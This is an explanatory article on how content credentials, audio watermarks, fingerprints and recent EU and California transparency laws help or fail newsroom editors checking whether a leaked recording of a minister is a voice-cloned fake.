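Credentials and watermarks work best when the person who made a recording wants others to know where it came from. Broadcasters want this, but someone who leaks a minister's phone call usually doesn't, and a forger has good reason to hide the origin. The schemes therefore give verifiers an advantage with material that news organisations publish themselves, but do little for the anonymous clips that give editors the most trouble.

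### Four recordings of one minister

Nobody appears to have timed editors with and without these tools, so the last column of the table is an estimate based on the checks each tool could replace.

| Recording | What the schemes add | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| A station's own interview, with its credentials intact | Proof that the station signed it and nobody has changed it since | A phone call to the station, for outsiders only |
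| A copy that somebody has altered, or a fake in the station's name | Sometimes a quick route to the station's original | Perhaps an hour for an altered copy, little for a complete invention |
| An anonymous leak | Usually nothing, occasionally a mark that exposes a fake | Usually none |
| A clone made with free software | Nothing, unless the forger leaves a mark in place | None |

The station's own editors gain nothing from checking the interview, because they have the original file and know the reporter who made it. But other newsrooms can use the signature to confirm in about a minute that the file came from the station, instead of phoning and waiting for an answer. The signature could also help years later if the minister denies having said the words. Young and colleagues argue that a digital signature on the original is the only trustworthy protection against claims that a genuine file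 is fake. However, it protects the file only from the moment of signing. A minister could still accuse the station of faking the interview before then, and the station would need its reporter's account and the full 20-minute recording.

The schemes could save the most time on altered copies. If a forger changed the minister's words and deleted the manifest, a surviving watermark could still lead the editor to the station's original to compare with the copy. Without a watermark, somebody has to recognise the interview or search the station's archive. The lookup works only if the station has watermarked the interview, stored the manifest and kept the original where other people can hear it.

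A forger can also clone a presenter's voice and invent a whole bulletin. A lookup finds nothing because no original exists, but it also finds nothing for a genuine bulletin that the station never marked. Ringing the station is still the quickest check, and the station has a strong reason to answer promptly.

For the minister's leaked clip, the editor should spend a few minutes looking for AI marks. Under the assumptions in the last section, a reported mark would raise the probability of a fake from 20% to 88%, which might be enough to decide before anyone returns the editor's calls. Most searches will find nothing. Valid credentials from a well-protected recorder would show when the recording was made and rule out later editing, but the recorder could still have captured a mimic or a cloned voice played through a loudspeaker.

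A forger using freely downloadable software can remove the step that adds a watermark. Young and colleagues expect malicious material from open-source models to carry no marks, and they see detectors as the main defence against it. If every large commercial service marks the speech it generates, forgers have more reason to use free software. Marking would then mostly catch people who are careless or in a hurry.

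### When a missing credential would start to count

A fake and an unsigned genuine recording look the same to a validator. How much a missing credential means depends on c, the share of genuine recordings of the same kind that reach the editor with their credentials intact. If forgers always leave credentials out, every fake lacks them, and so does a share 1 − c of genuine recordings. The odds that a clip is fake therefore change as follows:

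odds after finding no credential = odds before ÷ (1 − c)

The table starts, as before, from a 20% chance of a fake.

| Genuine recordings that arrive with credentials | Chance that a clip without them is fake |
|---|---|
| 1% | 20% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 99% | 96% |

When fewer than about 50% of genuine recordings arrive with credentials, a missing credential hardly changes the editor's estimate. When about 89% do, a missing credential is as informative as a flag from the good detector in the earlier example, which raised the probability to 69%.

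Getting 89% of genuine recordings to arrive with credentials is much harder than getting 89% of recorders to sign their files, because the source must also leave the credentials in place and every app that handles the file must preserve them. If 90% of recorders signed, 90% of sources kept the credentials and half of the apps preserved them, only about 40% of genuine recordings would arrive with credentials, and a clip without them would be 30% likely to be fake. To reach 89%, each of the three steps would have to succeed about 96% of the time.

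Adoption today is far lower, at least for sound. C2PA announced in February 2026 that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials, but that figure doesn't measure what share of recordings carry them. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no provenance information until the standard is more widespread. Since dedicated recorders that sign sound are hard to find, the share of leaked phone calls with credentials must be close to zero.

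The share of genuine recordings that carry credentials can vary greatly by type. A single station could sign everything it publishes, and an unsigned file supposedly straight from its website would immediately look suspicious. An unsigned copy from social media would not, because the platform could have removed the signature. Among anonymous leaks, the share may stay low even if every phone signs its recordings, because sources who fear exposure will remove the credentials.

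People may distrust unsigned recordings long before the probabilities justify it. Kaye and Dixon (2025), in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, point out that C2PA treats the lack of a validated signature as a break in a file's history, so missing data can count against the file. A photographer whose camera doesn't support the standard causes such a break without doing anything wrong. Young and colleagues also expect audiences to become more sceptical of unsigned material as they see more signed material. A minister could exploit that scepticism by citing missing credentials to dismiss a genuine leak, which would be a new form of the liar's dividend.

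A missing AI mark, by contrast, makes a clip slightly more likely to be genuine. In the last section's example, 30% of fakes came from generators that add a watermark, and finding no mark lowered the probability of a fake from 20% to 15%. If 80% of fakes came from such generators, that probability would fall to about 6%. This would be valuable evidence, but only if forgers didn't switch to generators that add no mark.

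### Where newsrooms lose credentials

One news organisation that adopted the standard early described its difficulties to Schellmann and colleagues, who did not name it. The software that brings photos and other media into its systems removed the manifests, and the organisation had to persuade the vendor to fix this. Its archive vendor then moved to a cloud system, which at first also seemed to remove them. It had not, but staff had to test the whole process again. The organisation can now keep manifests intact internally, but its publishing system still doesn't support them, so they don't reach readers.

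Other newsrooms have similar problems. At a summit that IPTC held at Reuters in Toronto in April 2026, Marcos Armstrong of the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada and Marianne Fjellhaug of Media Cluster Norway presented a framework for finding the points where credentials get lost. More than 20 media organisations had contributed to it. Kaptur (2026), a trade blog about visual media, lists the main causes:

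- Older tools strip the metadata when a file enters the system.
- Converting a file to another format invalidates the hash.
- The networks that deliver files to the public send them without their manifests.

Kaptur concludes that an unbroken chain from the camera to the audience isn't yet achievable in most newsrooms. Some parts of the chain are improving. Cloudflare, a large delivery network, has supported Content Credentials since February 2025, but Kaye and Dixon describe this support only for images.

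The framework also separates "pushed" content, which comes from verified internal sources, from "pulled" content, which comes from the public or outside feeds. Staff have to verify pulled content by hand before it joins the newsroom's trusted material. The minister's clip is pulled content, so even a newsroom with a perfect credential system would need to trace the source and make the calls. The framework recommends that an organisation add its own signature when it publishes, because each later edit would otherwise replace an earlier one. That signature helps the audience and other newsrooms, but too late to help the editor decide whether to publish.

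CBC/Radio-Canada and the European Broadcasting Union demonstrated a complete chain of credentials at the summit. They recorded video on a Sony camera that signs its files, edited it in Adobe Premiere, signed the finished version with a tool CBC had built, and played it in a player that checked the credentials. The demonstration used video and equipment chosen for the purpose. A radio station would need a recorder that signs sound, and support for credentials in its editing, archive and publishing systems.

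The published account of the Toronto framework doesn't include costs or staff hours. Schellmann and colleagues recommend that early adopters share their experiences so others can avoid the same problems. This would especially help a small station that can't press a vendor to change its product. IPTC has since published answers to common questions for broadcasters and announced that a technical paper on a standardised workflow framework is publicly available.

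### What platforms keep and show

A proper audit of platforms would upload the same signed audio files to each service, download them, and record whether the credentials survived and whether listeners could see them. Such results are hard to find for audio. Most of the evidence comes from people who work with credentials, and it isn't enough to calculate a percentage for each platform.

Accounts of how platforms handle provenance data are discouraging. Schellmann and colleagues report that verification experts have long asked social media companies to leave metadata attached to posts, but that the companies on C2PA's steering committee have chosen not to. Michael Lampe, a member of OpenAI's technical group, told Kaye and Dixon that the loss of metadata between systems was the "key blocker" to making them work together. Young and colleagues found that platforms display provenance in vastly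 different ways, which makes it hard for users to understand.

TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, and C2PA expects its experience to help the standard spread. Committee membership doesn't reliably show how an app treats uploaded files, since some member companies still strip metadata. A newsroom can test this itself by posting a signed clip from a test account on the platforms it monitors most, then downloading it to see whether the metadata survives. The test would take an afternoon, and staff would have to repeat it whenever a platform changed its software.

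### The argument for continuing

Supporters of credentials can point out that digital signatures, unlike detectors, don't become easier to defeat as voice generators improve. A forger still has to steal a signing key, trick a signing device or persuade an authority to issue a misleading certificate. If credentials spread, verifiers would have one check that doesn't need retraining after each new generator.

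The rules on whose signatures count have also become stricter. According to Kaptur, a company could once join the interim trust list by doing little more than emailing its certificate. Now its products must first pass C2PA's conformance programme. At the summit, Bruce MacCormack, who chairs IPTC's provenance committee, described a draft statement from the music, entertainment, advertising and news industries. In it, they say C2PA's signature is not enough by itself and ask for a second one that identifies the person or organisation responsible for the content.

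Some evidence suggests that audiences respond to credentials. Project Reynir, run by Media Cluster Norway, tested them on news images with about 2,000 news consumers in three countries. Kaptur reports that provenance information increased trust in the image and its source, and that less trusted outlets gained most. This fits the suggestion in Schellmann and colleagues' report that credentials might help local news organisations, but that a well-known national outlet could weaken its reputation by implying that its name is no longer enough to earn trust.

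Higher trust is a limited measure of success because people might trust signed images more without getting better at telling genuine images from fakes. The published summary of the Norwegian study doesn't include a result on whether they got better. The study also covers images, which can be displayed with an icon, whereas radio listeners can't see an icon and a voice message may have nowhere to put one.

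### Privacy for sources and reporters

The information that makes a manifest useful to an editor can also endanger a source. Kaye and Dixon report that tools based on the standard can record details including latitude, longitude, altitude, time, and the make and model of the device. Suppose six people attended a private meeting with the minister and one recorded it. A manifest that gives the time, place and phone model might identify that person to anyone who knows which phones the six carry.

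C2PA lets users remove some details from a manifest and asks developers to make collecting personal information optional. Kaye and Dixon doubt this is enough, because users can't remove every type of statement and a product may not follow the guidance on consent. They quote C2PA's own analysis of possible harms, in which it acknowledges that tools might add sensitive information automatically and that governments could misuse the system.

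The methods for restoring lost manifests increase the risk. A source may delete the manifest from a file but leave a watermark in the audio, which someone else could use to recover the deleted details. C2PA's harms analysis warns that such a lookup may find earlier versions that contain sensitive information. A newsroom that receives a leaked file should therefore check for watermarks as well as metadata before publishing any of the audio. Even short extracts might still carry a watermark, but a reporter's reading of the transcript would not.

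Schellmann and colleagues report that newsrooms already face these trade-offs. Publishing a full manifest may break privacy law in some places. In hostile countries, authorities might use the manifests to track reporters, so some news organisations send photographers there with equipment that doesn't support the standard. Their pictures appear without credentials beside signed ones from safer places, and readers may trust the pictures from dangerous places less. Freelancers and members of the public who lack equipment that supports the standard would be at the same disadvantage.

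These objections are strongest when people need credentials to be believed. They matter less for the station's interview, because the minister knows about the recording and the reporter's name is public. Kaye and Dixon finished their technical research in May 2025 and didn't review the conformance programme, so their doubts about who can sign as a trusted source may be partly out of date. Their privacy concerns don't depend on that programme.

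### Combining manifests, watermarks and fingerprints

Each method can fail, so Young and colleagues examined what happens when a company uses manifests, watermarks and fingerprints together and links them through shared databases. A manifest might be valid, might not match the file, or might be missing, and the watermark and fingerprint each have several possible results. Of the 60 combinations they found could arise through attacks and errors, 20 justified high confidence in the file's provenance.

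All 20 combinations that gave high confidence depend on one of two routes. In one, the file has a valid manifest whose hash matches its contents. In the other, the manifest is missing, but a watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash matches. A watermark or fingerprint without a matching hash never gave high confidence. The combinations aren't equally likely, so 20 out of 60 doesn't mean that a third of real files would reach high confidence.

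Both routes need an exact copy of the signed sound. The second still works when someone has removed only the manifest, but it fails as soon as an app recompresses the audio. That excludes most of what an editor receives through messaging apps and social media. The researchers also assumed that software had created and signed the media in a well-protected online service.

Young and colleagues suggest that public tools should normally show only high-confidence results, since people may read too much into weaker ones. They would still give the weaker results to forensic investigators, and they mention journalists among those who might use them in a wider inquiry. This is sensible for the minister's clip. A partial match to an old interview might be a useful lead for a reporter who listens to both recordings, but it could mislead a member of the public who sees only the word "match".

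### True marks that mislead

Accurate provenance information can still help a liar. In one of Young and colleagues' examples, an attacker takes a genuine photograph, uses an AI tool to make a trivial change, and receives a correctly signed file that records the use of AI. A crude validator reports that AI generated or modified the image, and viewers conclude that the whole picture is fake. A better validator shows which part changed and what the original looked like.

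The same trick would work on sound. An ally of the minister could use an AI editor to replace a cough in the genuine leak, then post the watermarked version as proof that the recording is synthetic. A newsroom could expose this by comparing the copy with an earlier one and, if the watermark system can locate the mark, by checking which seconds carry it. Until then, the watermark would appear to support the denial.

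Young and colleagues describe another version, aimed at AI detectors, in which the attacker uses a genuine picture to generate a very similar synthetic one. A detector correctly identifies the copy as AI-made, and the attacker uses that result to discredit the original. With audio, somebody could have a clone of the minister's voice read the exact words of the real leak. Reporters would then find two nearly identical clips online, one with an AI watermark, and might assume that both came from the forger. Differences in timing, breathing and background noise would show that they are separate recordings, but finding those differences takes longer than checking a detector's result.

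An attacker can also make a fake look genuine by stripping its marks, signing it with a stolen certificate and adding a statement that a camera or microphone captured it. To counter this, the issuer needs to withdraw the certificate quickly and validators need to update their lists. Until that happens the fake would pass the check, so an editor should keep checking a sensational clip if its valid signature comes from an unfamiliar device.

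Young and colleagues expect well-resourced attackers, such as intelligence services, to be able to defeat even the best manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. They cite research that removed watermarks almost completely with minimal loss of image or sound quality.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to ensure that synthetic audio, images, video and text carry a machine-readable mark and are detectable as artificial. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. An organisation that uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose this to the people who see or hear it. A station that dubs the minister's interview with a voice clone would probably have to tell listeners.

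The EU's transparency obligations for AI systems began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July and now in force, amended the AI Act. Under the change, systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to mark their output, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). That extension has ended, so all voice generators within the law's scope must now mark their output. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*.

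The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June to help companies comply (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The code generally asks providers to use several layers of marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The Commission has found no single technique that meets the Act's standard (Paul Weiss, *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*). A company that adds only metadata would therefore have trouble arguing that it complies.

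The rules leave several gaps that matter to an editor. The Commission's guidelines, which aren't legally binding, give these examples:

- A private individual who makes a deepfake for personal reasons and posts it on social media has no duty under the Act to label it. The company that provided the tool must still mark the file.
- Platforms and broadcasters that only pass on other people's material don't have to preserve its marks, though the Commission strongly encourages them to.
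- The duties apply to complete open-source AI systems, but not to the models and other components that developers release separately for others to build into a system.
- A foreign provider that hasn't offered its system in the EU isn't caught merely because somebody uses its output there in an unforeseeable or unauthorised way.

Someone can therefore assemble a working voice cloner at home from free components, and its makers will have had no legal duty to mark its speech. If the person works for a political campaign, the campaign must disclose the fake, but a campaign willing to invent a bribe is unlikely to do so. The law could still let authorities fine the people responsible afterwards, if they can identify them.

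The Act also exempts AI tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the material. Many genuine interviews should therefore not get an AI mark when a producer reduces the background noise. But if companies interpret the exemption differently, two cleaned recordings might carry different marks.

### What California requires

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending bill, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, had delayed it from 1 January. The act applies to providers whose generative AI systems are publicly accessible in the state and have more than one million monthly visitors or users. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), these providers must hide a disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, offer users the option of a disclosure that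 people can see or hear, and provide a free public tool for detecting their own material. Young and colleagues report that the hidden disclosure includes the provider's name, the version of the system and the creation date. The free tool may be the most useful part for editors, because even a small newsroom can use it to check for a company's marks.

From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must also look for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, show users what it indicates about AI or a capture device, and keep it where technically feasible. The duty to keep the data addresses stripping, which EU law only discourages. According to the National Law Review, large online platforms include public-facing social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms, so there is some doubt about whether the duties cover voice messages in private chats.

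The other duty is that sites hosting generative AI for download must not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the required disclosures, according to a summary of the amendment by the legislation tracker Plural Policy (2025). According to Mondaq's *New obligations under the California AI Transparency Act and companion chatbot law*, this covers sites offering source code or model weights to Californians, even free of charge. California is therefore trying to reach the free cloning software that the EU's rules partly miss.

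The rule will probably make voice cloners that don't mark their output harder to find, but it won't remove copies people have already downloaded, and a user with the source code may be able to disable the marking. A site breaks the rule only if it knows that a system doesn't mark its output, and enforcement against a host abroad would be difficult. Small commercial voice services can also fall below the one-million-user threshold for the main duties.

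Young and colleagues criticise the California law for requiring disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which they consider technically unachievable, although the law limits this requirement to what is feasible. They also worry that platforms will have to display any metadata that follows a recognised standard, including ordinary metadata that anyone can edit. A forger could then change the date on an old recording of the minister, and a platform would present the false date as provenance.

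From 1 January 2028, manufacturers of new photo, video or audio recording devices for sale in California must let users add provenance data to what they capture. This could raise the share of genuine recordings with credentials, because many manufacturers would probably add the feature to models sold elsewhere, but people will take years to replace their current phones and recorders. The law requires only that users have the option, and a person who secretly records a minister would have good reason to leave it off.
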